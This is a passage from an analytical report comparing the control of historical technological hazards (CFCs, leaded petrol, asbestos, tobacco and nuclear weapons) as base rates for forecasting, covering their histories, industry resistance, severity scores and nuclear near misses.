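A larger leak is legal because the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) attributes the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. Actual emissions are higher and, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

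The last full assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in 2022, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). In 2025 NASA and NOAA still projected recovery over the Antarctic in the late 2060s. A year later they projected the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of the year, so these dates are worth checking against the new assessment.

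The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually strong. The amount of ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better guide. It has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, as Montzka says in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

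### Leaded petrol and its seventy years

GM began selling leaded petrol in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. The following year it set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to market the additive, tetraethyl lead, which passes easily through the skin and damages the brain. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey after hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. Newspapers called the product "loony gas". Including deaths at DuPont's and GM's own plants, more than a dozen workers had died by 1925. New York City and several other places banned sales.

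In May 1925 Ethyl stopped selling its additive, tetraethyl lead, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who worried more about lead in the streets than in the factories, gave the first credible warning of large-scale harm. He correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

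Cumming appointed a committee, which had about seven months to work. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause disease that a short study could not detect, and asked the government to continue the research. The government did not, and Ethyl, GM and DuPont instead paid for a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati under Robert Kehoe, who dominated the subject for the next forty years. By the late 1930s about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

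Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, and harmless below the level at which workers fell ill. His evidence included measurements of Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and still had lead in their bodies. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that Kehoe had mistaken a common level of lead for a natural one. Patterson had needed extremely clean samples to measure the age of the Earth, and had learned that lead from modern industry contaminated almost everything, including other people's laboratories. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

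Patterson had shown that people were exposed to lead, but not that it harmed them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman compared schoolchildren with high and low levels of lead in their milk teeth. None had symptoms, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests. Needleman and David Gee later told the history of leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

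American control had already begun by then, largely because the Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut other exhaust pollutants. The practical way to do this was to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. The EPA also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds, and in 1976 it won a lawsuit Ethyl had brought to stop them. A 1985 rule lowered the limit on lead by about 90% from January 1986, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Japan had phased out leaded petrol in the 1980s, most of the European Union did so by 2000, and sub-Saharan Africa followed around 2006. Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

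### Separating petrol from other lead

In the best-known estimate, Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield calculated in 2011 that the phase-out was preventing about 1.2 million premature deaths a year. UNEP used the figure when it announced the end of leaded petrol. The estimate rests largely on extrapolation from a few national studies and could easily be several times too high. That would hardly matter for the severity threshold of ten million deaths over a century, which averages 100,000 a year, a twelfth of their estimate.

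Current estimates of deaths from lead include exposure from sources other than petrol. The World Health Organization attributes about 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimate 5.5 million for 2019, which is higher because they counted more of lead's effects on the heart. Much of today's exposure comes from paint, batteries, cookware, spices and old pipes. Some comes from petrol burned decades ago, since lead stays in soil and bone.

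Two pieces of evidence help to show how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. In the late 1970s researchers in Italy replaced the lead in petrol sold around Turin with Australian lead, which has a different mix of isotopes, and then looked for it in people's blood. Petrol supplied about a quarter of the lead in the blood of adults in Turin, and a smaller share in the countryside. In the United States, average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead going into petrol roughly halved. If nothing else had changed, these figures would mean that petrol had supplied about 70% of Americans' blood lead. But canners were also giving up lead solder in those years, so 70% is probably too high.

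These shares can be applied to lost intelligence. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from all sources, measured in blood, had taken about 824 million IQ points from Americans alive in 2015, or 2.6 per person. Economists have valued one IQ point at roughly $18,000 in lifetime earnings. If petrol accounts for 70% of the loss, its share is about $10.4 trillion, which passes the threshold for global harm with American children alone. If it accounts for 25%, its share is $3.7 trillion, and adult deaths and harm to children elsewhere would have to add $6.3 trillion to reach the threshold, the equivalent of about 100,000 deaths a year over sixty years. They probably do, so this report classes the realised severity of leaded petrol as global.

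Whether control of leaded petrol was timely depends on how fast the harm would have grown without it. Suppose that leaded petrol was in general use from 1950, that effective control arrived worldwide in about 1995, and that we count harm until 2025, a century after Henderson's warning. If the yearly harm would have stayed constant without control, 60% of it (45 of 75 years) had occurred by 1995, and control was late. If the harm would have grown by 2% a year as people drove more, only 42% had occurred by then, and the same control was timely. It would be odd to call a seventy-year delay a success because use of the product was still growing.

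Leaded petrol counts as a case of late control, partly because of catalytic converters. The convention for potential severity still allows for people giving up a product for reasons other than its danger, and carmakers would have needed unleaded petrol for their converters even if lead had been harmless. So most of the harm that leaded petrol was ever going to do had probably been done by the time control was effective. A reader who thinks that governments would not have required converters without the worry about lead could reasonably disagree.

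### Whether concentration made the difference

In 1925 Ethyl was the only company selling the lead additive, which gives a Herfindahl index of 10,000. A few other firms entered the market after the patents expired. In 1974 DuPont had 38.4% of the American market, Ethyl 33.5%, PPG 16.2% and Nalco 11.8%, for an index of about 3,000. By the 2000s Innospec supplied nearly all the additive still used in road fuel. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq, and its British subsidiary admitted to bribing officials in Indonesia to keep buying the additive.

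Leaded petrol was therefore more concentrated than CFCs at every stage, yet control took about three times as long. Having few producers is not sufficient for fast control, but it can help. When Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, leaded petrol disappeared from American pumps almost at once, which would have been impossible with five hundred makers. But Ethyl could restart sales just as easily. Having few producers makes a hazard easier to stop once somebody with power wants to, but it also makes it easier for the producers to agree on a defence and pay for it.

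Several other differences between the cases might explain the gap.

Both products had substitutes, although substitutes are the usual explanation for their different outcomes. Spray cans could use hydrocarbons or a simple pump. For engines, Midgley himself had shown that alcohol prevents knock, and from the 1940s refineries could raise the octane of petrol without lead. The cases differ more in who stood to profit from the substitutes. Any farmer could make alcohol, and GM could not patent it, whereas DuPont could expect to sell whatever replaced Freon. Substitutes are also not always safe. Many refiners later replaced lead with the compound MTBE, which got into groundwater, and the European Environment Agency devoted a chapter to it in 2001.

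GM's behaviour is the best evidence that profit mattered. It defended leaded petrol in the 1920s, when it owned half of Ethyl. It sold that share in 1962, and in 1970 it asked for unleaded petrol because lead would damage its catalytic converters. Ethyl, which depended on the additive, went to court to defend it. Profit can't be the whole explanation, though, because DuPont fought the science on CFCs for over a decade with little revenue at stake.

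What the evidence pointed to seems to have mattered more than how visible the harm was. The public knew in 1924 that lead had killed factory workers, and the United States banned CFC spray cans seven years before anybody reported the ozone hole. The workers' deaths suggested that the factory needed better ventilation, and the industry provided it. Nobody could blame careless workers for a hole over the Antarctic. But the negotiators of 1987 did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused the hole. That proof came over the following months, so it explains the amendments of 1990 and 1992 better than the original treaty.

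The difference in outcomes fits better with who controlled the research. Industry paid for most of the work on lead until the 1960s, and Patterson came to the subject by accident from another field. CFC producers also funded research, but Molina and Rowland worked at a public university. Government agencies in Britain and the United States made the decisive measurements, so no single laboratory could have delayed research on CFCs for forty years.

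The date of the warning may matter more than any of this. In 1925 the Surgeon General had no legal power to ban leaded petrol, and no environmental agency existed. The EPA opened in 1970, and within 16 years it had cut the lead in American petrol by more than 90%. Measured from 1970, control of lead in the United States was slightly faster than control of CFCs. On this view the two hazards were about equally hard to control, and lead took longer only because the warning came 45 years before the EPA existed. This explanation fits poorer countries less well, because many of them kept leaded petrol for decades after the American decision, when the evidence and the alternatives were available to everyone.

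### How much two linked cases can support

Two cases cannot separate five explanations. They also say very little about how often concentrated hazards come under fast control. If the true share is *q*, the probability of getting one fast case and one slow case is

2*q*(1 − *q*).

If a hazard with few producers has probability *q* of being controlled quickly, the chance that exactly one of two independent cases is controlled quickly is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This equals 0.42 whether *q* is 70% or 30%, so someone who thinks concentration usually leads to fast control and someone who thinks it rarely does should be equally unsurprised by this pair. Writers also tend to pair the two cases because they ended differently, which is selection on the outcome.

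The cases are not independent either. They share an inventor and two of the main companies, and DuPont owned about a quarter of GM until a court made it sell the shares in the 1960s. Two outcomes with a correlation of *ρ* carry as much information about an average as 2/(1 + *ρ*) independent cases, so with a correlation of 0.5, the pair counts as about 1.3 cases.

The long struggle over lead probably helped to speed up the control of CFCs, making the two outcomes less alike. In the 1976 lawsuit over lead, the court let the EPA act on a risk of harm without waiting for proof. The next year Congress wrote that standard into the Clean Air Act and gave the agency power over substances that might damage the ozone layer. The EPA used this power in 1988 to impose the Montreal Protocol's cuts on American producers. A forecaster who counts lead and CFCs as independent cases will miss this connection.

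In the records below, leaded petrol counts as "partly new" because lead poisoning had been known since antiquity, but no existing law or agency plainly covered leaded petrol in 1925. Onset counts as slow for both hazards because about 35 years passed between the spread of CFC spray cans around 1950 and the discovery of the ozone hole, and about 40 between the general use of leaded petrol and the first clear measurements of its effect on children.

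CFCs were a new kind of hazard with a slow onset, and their production was moderately concentrated. The potential harm ranged from serious to global, while the realised harm has been low to serious. The hazard was confirmed and brought under control in time, and there has been no catastrophe so far.

Leaded petrol was a partly new hazard with a slow onset, and its production was highly concentrated. Both its potential and its realised severity were global. The hazard was confirmed and eventually controlled, but control came late. It has not caused a catastrophe so far.

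## Asbestos and tobacco: slow harm from familiar materials

Asbestos and cigarettes usually take decades to kill, and both were everyday products when doctors began to warn about them. A forecaster who wants only fast or unfamiliar hazards in the reference class will leave them out. Both had very bad outcomes, so leaving them out raises the success rate. The reasons for excluding them therefore need careful checking.

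### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat, which made them useful in pipe lagging, brake linings and cement. Mining began at Thetford in Quebec in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were demonstrably injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that policymakers had her report and two similar ones, and ignored them.

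In 1899 a London doctor saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said that the nine people working in his carding room when he started had all died. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but said that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the nine. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

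The first proper health study came in 1930, when two British inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. The true rates were probably higher, since the study missed anyone who had left because of illness. Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, not the riskier work of installing the product. Inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

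In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company had commissioned the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 the pathologist Christopher Wagner and his colleagues described 47 people from the asbestos-mining areas of South Africa with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. All but two had been near asbestos, some only as children who played on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, which took about 40 years on average to appear.

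Long delays like this also slow the science. Whenever a factory improved its dust control, its managers could say the earlier findings no longer applied. Nobody could test that for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to develop, and by then the conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". At a New York conference in 1964, one study of the Rochdale workers suggested the danger might be over. At the same conference, Irving Selikoff reported that 339 of 392 American workers with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis. He had used trade union records because the company he first approached wouldn't show him its own.

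### Bans, lawsuits and the mines still open

Iceland banned all uses of asbestos in 1983, before any other country, according to IISD's *Asbestos*. Germany followed in 1993 and France in 1997. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. Britain banned white asbestos (chrysotile) in 1999, having already banned the blue and brown kinds, and the European Union's ban took full effect in 2005. Canada did not ban asbestos until 2018.

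In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban in 1991. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. The rule required imports of raw fibre to stop that May, but it gives some chlorine plants until 2036 to replace their asbestos filters. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to rework the rule, then dropped the plan (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025).

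On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the 2024 asbestos rule. Writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) held that none of the challengers had shown standing, the right to bring the case. The challengers included chemical industry associations, which thought the rule too strict, and unions and doctors, who thought it too weak. The rule is the first asbestos ban under the main American chemicals law to survive an appeal, according to Gelman (2026) in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*. But the court did not decide whether the EPA had the power to make the rule, and the rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The EPA now plans to propose a rule on that asbestos by June 2027, about 18 months after its deadline, according to Rodgers (2026) in *EPA Delays Legacy Asbestos Rule Again,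 Seeks Industry Data*.

American asbestos use had almost ended before the 2024 ban, so the ban's date is a poor guide to when control began. In *Asbestos*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Flanagan (2026) reports that American consumption fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to no more than 500 tonnes in any year since 2018. More than 99.9% of that decline came before the ban, and Flanagan attributes it to health and liability problems. An insulation worker won a landmark case in 1973, and by 1982 claims had driven Johns Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, to file for bankruptcy. Lawsuits brought about much of the reduction that regulators had failed to achieve, but only after millions of people had breathed the dust.

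Four countries still mine asbestos on a large scale. Flanagan estimates that in 2025 Russia mined 310,000 tonnes, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. Brazil's supreme court ruled in 2017 that mining and using asbestos was unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023, but the country's one producer was still exporting in 2025. World consumption was about 930,000 tonnes in 2025. Kameda, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Asbestos*, put the peak at 4.7 million tonnes in 1980.

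Deaths from asbestos come long after its use. *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that asbestos at work caused about 230,700 cancer deaths worldwide in 2023. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) gives more than 200,000 a year, based on estimates for 2016. The older figure of 107,000, which is still common, comes from earlier methods, so the difference doesn't mean that deaths have doubled. The 2023 estimate relies on exposure inferred from mesothelioma deaths, so it is probably too low for countries where doctors often miss that diagnosis. In the United States, mesothelioma deaths are still rising half a century after asbestos consumption peaked, although the age-adjusted rate has fallen by 31% since 1990 (HealthDay, *Mesothelioma Diagnoses and Deaths Still Increasing*, 2026).

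### How doctors tied smoking to lung cancer

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained part of the rise, and some researchers suspected car exhaust or the tar on new roads. Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill investigated with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. This is much quicker than following healthy people until some fall ill.

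They arranged interviews with 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals, and with 709 other patients matched to them by sex, age group and hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked. Of the 649 men without it, 27 had never smoked. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times higher among the men with cancer:

(647/2) ÷ (622/27) ≈ 14.

Because the cancer group included only two non-smokers, that number could easily have been much higher or lower. The amounts smoked were better evidence. About 26% of the men with cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the men in the comparison group. Interviewers who expected a link might have pressed the cancer patients harder, so Doll and Hill also looked at patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients' smoking resembled that of the comparison group.

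Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier, also in 1950. Of the 605 men with lung cancer they studied, 96.5% had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of other male patients. A German doctor, Franz Hermann Müller, had reported the link in 1939, but few people outside Germany noticed. The first credible warning that reached policymakers in the main cigarette markets therefore dates from 1950.

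### Manufactured doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the big American tobacco companies met in a New York hotel and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. The companies then set up a research committee, which for decades funded scientists and told the public that the question was open. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

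Companies can create what historians call manufactured doubt without faking any results. Le Menestrel and Rode point out in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that science has no fixed level of confidence at which a risk becomes proven. How much proof to require is a political choice, so a company can always ask for more. It can also choose which studies to fund. Suppose a product causes cancer, but a small study has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. A company that funds ten such studies should expect seven to find nothing, and it can cite all seven honestly. Tobacco companies also organised symposia. The proceedings usually weren't peer reviewed, but later papers could cite them like any other publication.

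In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry could veto nominees to the committee, which made it harder to call the committee biased. Warnings appeared on cigarette packets in 1966, and cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. Roughly 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about one in ten does now.

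The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The treaty requires health warnings on at least 30% of the main sides of each packet, and bans on advertising where national constitutions permit. It also requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. It does not limit cigarette production, whereas the Montreal Protocol set a schedule for cutting CFC production.

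The World Health Organization estimates that the share of adults who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth in 2024. Around 1.2 billion people still use it. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke.

Smoking also made the danger of asbestos harder to prove, because it gave asbestos workers a second possible cause of lung cancer. Gee and Greenberg cite research that found the risk of lung cancer was about 5 times normal with asbestos alone, 10 times with smoking alone, and over 50 times with both. If an asbestos worker who smokes has 50 times the normal risk, removing the asbestos would cut that risk by 80%, and removing the cigarettes would cut it by 90%. Adding the two death tolls therefore counts many of the same people twice, and the two cases, like CFCs and leaded petrol, are not fully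 independent.

### The case for leaving them out

Asbestos and tobacco killed people one at a time, mostly late in life, while governments and hospitals went on working. They never threatened to overwhelm a society, which is the danger people usually have in mind when they cite precedents. A government that puts off a slow problem may still act quickly on a fast one, because voters can see the damage and the officials responsible are still in office. In 1924, for example, New York City banned leaded petrol within days of deaths at a New Jersey plant.

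Smokers also partly chose the risk. Cigarette packets in rich countries have carried warnings for decades, and some people read them and smoke anyway. A free society may decide to let them, as it lets people drink or climb mountains. On this view, many of the deaths result from a decision to respect people's choices rather than a failure to control technology.

Asbestos and tobacco provide very little evidence about whether scientists and engineers can make a dangerous new technology safe, because the solution for both was to stop using them. Builders had other materials, and nobody has to smoke. By 1964, long before governments acted, most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma and that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The remaining fight was between profitable companies and the people they harmed.

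### The case for counting them

Onset speed is a fair criterion for choosing which hazards to include in the base rate. But CFCs also caused harm slowly, so anyone who excludes tobacco for being slow has to exclude the ozone treaty too, a success most optimists would want to keep.

The cases differ in novelty. The danger from CFCs was new in kind. Asbestos counts as familiar, because factory inspectors in 1898 already knew that dust damages lungs and had powers over dusty workplaces. Tobacco is partly new, because doctors knew that soot and some mine air could cause cancer but no agency was clearly responsible for cigarettes. A forecaster can fairly restrict the class to hazards that are new in kind, but it is less clear that this improves the forecast. A country that fails to control a familiar danger, even with inspectors already in place, might do worse with a new one. On the other hand,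 people get used to familiar dangers. The historians Geoffrey Tweedale and Jock McCulloch, quoted in Prospect, write that industrialised societies had long accepted disease and death at work as normal.

The harm from asbestos and tobacco was only partly a matter of personal choice. Asbestos workers often took their jobs without knowing the risk, and the South African children had no choice. Nicotine is addictive, most smokers start in their teens, and tobacco companies told them for decades that the danger was unproven. Second-hand smoke alone kills 1.6 million people a year, enough to pass the threshold of 10 million deaths in under seven years.

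The point about settled science has a more basic flaw, because a long gap between proof and action is part of the outcome. Excluding a hazard for that gap means excluding it because people failed to control it. Writers make the same mistake when they remember CFCs as a technical problem and tobacco as a political one. DuPont also resisted, but it gave in, so the politics of CFCs are easier to forget.

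Organised resistance is also too common to leave out of the reference class. In nearly all the cases that Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed, companies had warnings and expected to profit by carrying on. The European Environment Agency suggested in 2001 that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. The agency mostly studied neglected warnings, so its cases can't show how often resistance succeeds. They do suggest that resistance is the most common cause of failure, and leaving it out will make managing technology look easier than it is.

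### Hard to solve or hard to get done

Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "hard" in "hard technological risk". A risk is technically hard if nobody knows how to prevent the harm at a bearable cost, even when everyone wants to. It is politically hard if people know how to prevent the harm but those who would lose from prevention can block it.

Asbestos was mostly a political problem. Flanagan lists more than a dozen substitutes, from glass fibre to cellulose. Murray (1990) still argued in *Asbestos* that the material was useful if industry controlled it properly, but he too was describing a danger that people knew how to handle. Tobacco is similar, although curing addiction is technically difficult, as is safely removing old asbestos from buildings. Both cases therefore belong in the base rate only if "hard" means hard to get done rather than technically hard.

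The technical meaning also excludes cases that optimists want to keep. A state can stop building nuclear weapons without inventing anything, but the hard part is getting its rivals to stop too. Anyone who leaves out tobacco because the obstacle was political should leave out nuclear weapons for the same reason.

Preventing harm takes both steps:

P(control) = P(someone finds a solution) × P(people adopt it, given that it exists).

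If people find solutions to 90% of dangerous technologies and adopt half of those solutions, they control 45% of the dangers. A list that leaves out political failures gives a figure closer to 90%. That figure is a reasonable measure of how often science and engineering succeed, but people who say "we've done it before" are claiming that solutions were both found and adopted, so the base rate for their claim should include both asbestos and tobacco.

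### Scoring the two cases

Asbestos is close to the severity threshold. At the current rate, it kills 10 million people in about 43 years, but annual deaths were far lower for most of the century after Deane's warning in 1898. The toll by 1998 was probably a few million. Exposure before 1998 had made millions more deaths unavoidable, and including them probably brings the total above 10 million.

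Whether asbestos counts as controlled depends on whether current use is compared with its peak or with what it would have been without the bans and lawsuits. World consumption is a fifth of its 1980 peak, which misses the standard of a tenth. If consumption would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it is now 8% of what it would have been, which meets the standard. Because four countries still mine asbestos on a large scale, "too early to say" is the safer entry.

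Richard Peto and Alan Lopez estimated around 2001 that smoking had killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and would kill about 450 million more by 2050 if people kept smoking as they did then. That makes roughly 550 million deaths in the century after 1950. About half of them have already happened, and many of today's smokers will die of past smoking even if they quit, so control can no longer be timely. The projection already reflected the decline of smoking in rich countries. If nobody had reacted at all, the total might have passed a tenth of humanity.

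Concentration is harder to judge. A small group of companies in Quebec mined most of the world's asbestos in 1898, which suggests a medium or high concentration index. In 1950 a few firms dominated each national cigarette market, but the world index was low because different companies and state monopolies supplied different countries. Today China's state tobacco company makes nearly half of the world's cigarettes, which alone adds about 2,000 points to the index. The Chinese government owns the company and is also the government that would have to restrain it.

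Asbestos was a familiar material with a slow onset of harm and a medium to high concentration of producers. Its potential and realised severity are both rated serious to global. The hazard is confirmed and was not controlled in time. It is too early to say whether it will eventually be controlled, but it has caused no catastrophe so far.

Tobacco's potential severity is global to extreme, and its realised severity is global. The hazard was partly new and slow in onset, and producer concentration was low. The hazard has been confirmed, but it was not controlled in time, and it is too early to say whether it will eventually be controlled. The case is classed as having had no catastrophe so far.

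## Nuclear weapons: extreme potential harm and an unfinished record

CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco cause harm through ordinary use, so a forecaster can estimate that harm from sales and death rates. Nuclear weapons could cause more harm than any of them, but nearly all of it would come in a war that has not happened, so there is no final outcome to score.

### Use, spread and arsenals since 1945

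The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nuclear-armed states have fought in Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands and Ukraine, and India and Pakistan have fought each other.

The weapons have also spread to far fewer countries than people feared in the 1960s. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 China and Israel had joined the four, and India had tested a device. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus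 and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil began work towards a bomb and stopped. Kennedy was describing a world without controls, so the small number of nuclear states doesn't prove him wrong.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals in separate treaties. The world total fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, but the 2026 figure includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that about 9,745 of the 12,187 were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

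### After New START

Most of the treaties that limited nuclear arsenals have ended. *Правила Судного дня* ("Doomsday Rules"), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, traces the sequence. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, the treaty banning medium-range missiles ended in 2019, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections and data exchanges under it had already stopped.

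Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits informally and that the United States let the treaty lapse without answering. Two days later Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that by August the two governments had no informal arrangement and no contacts on the subject. It also quoted Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, who knew of no evidence that the United States had exceeded the old limits but saw many signs that it was preparing to expand. Arsenals can stay within limits that are not legally binding, as they did when both sides largely observed the limits of the 1979 SALT II treaty for years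 although the Senate never ratified it.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. In a statement published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the statement sets out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Xi Jinping also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*. Such a mechanism might matter more than a cap on warheads, because several of the best-known near misses began with a misunderstanding or a faulty warning.

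### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The ships' crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the submarine had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Other Soviet veterans have doubted that Savitsky seriously meant to fire.

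On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and missile crews went on alert. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so even if he had wrongly reported an attack, other people would have had to accept his report before a launch.

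Pessimists and optimists both cite these incidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1993 that complex organisations will keep producing such accidents and that extra safety devices can cause new ones. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed the famous cases in 2017 and concluded that prudence and working safeguards had kept them well short of war. Neither can observe how likely each incident was to lead to nuclear use, and small differences in that probability matter a great deal. In 2014, Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, listed 13 near misses. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all 13 was 88%, but it falls to 51% if each had a 5% chance.

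### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Early estimates counted mainly blast, fire and radiation. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment reported government studies estimating that a large Soviet attack would kill between 35% and 77% of Americans within thirty days. The estimates varied partly because the studies made different assumptions about shelter, evacuation and where the bombs would explode. In 1984 a World Health Organization committee estimated that a war fought with about half the world's arsenal would kill 1.15 billion people, nearly a quarter of humanity at the time.

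In the best-known recent estimate of deaths from nuclear war, most are from famine. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia in which burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In their model, the explosions killed 360 million people, and the soot then blocked so much sunlight that more than 5 billion starved within two years. They also modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 250 warheads, in which about 2 billion people starved.

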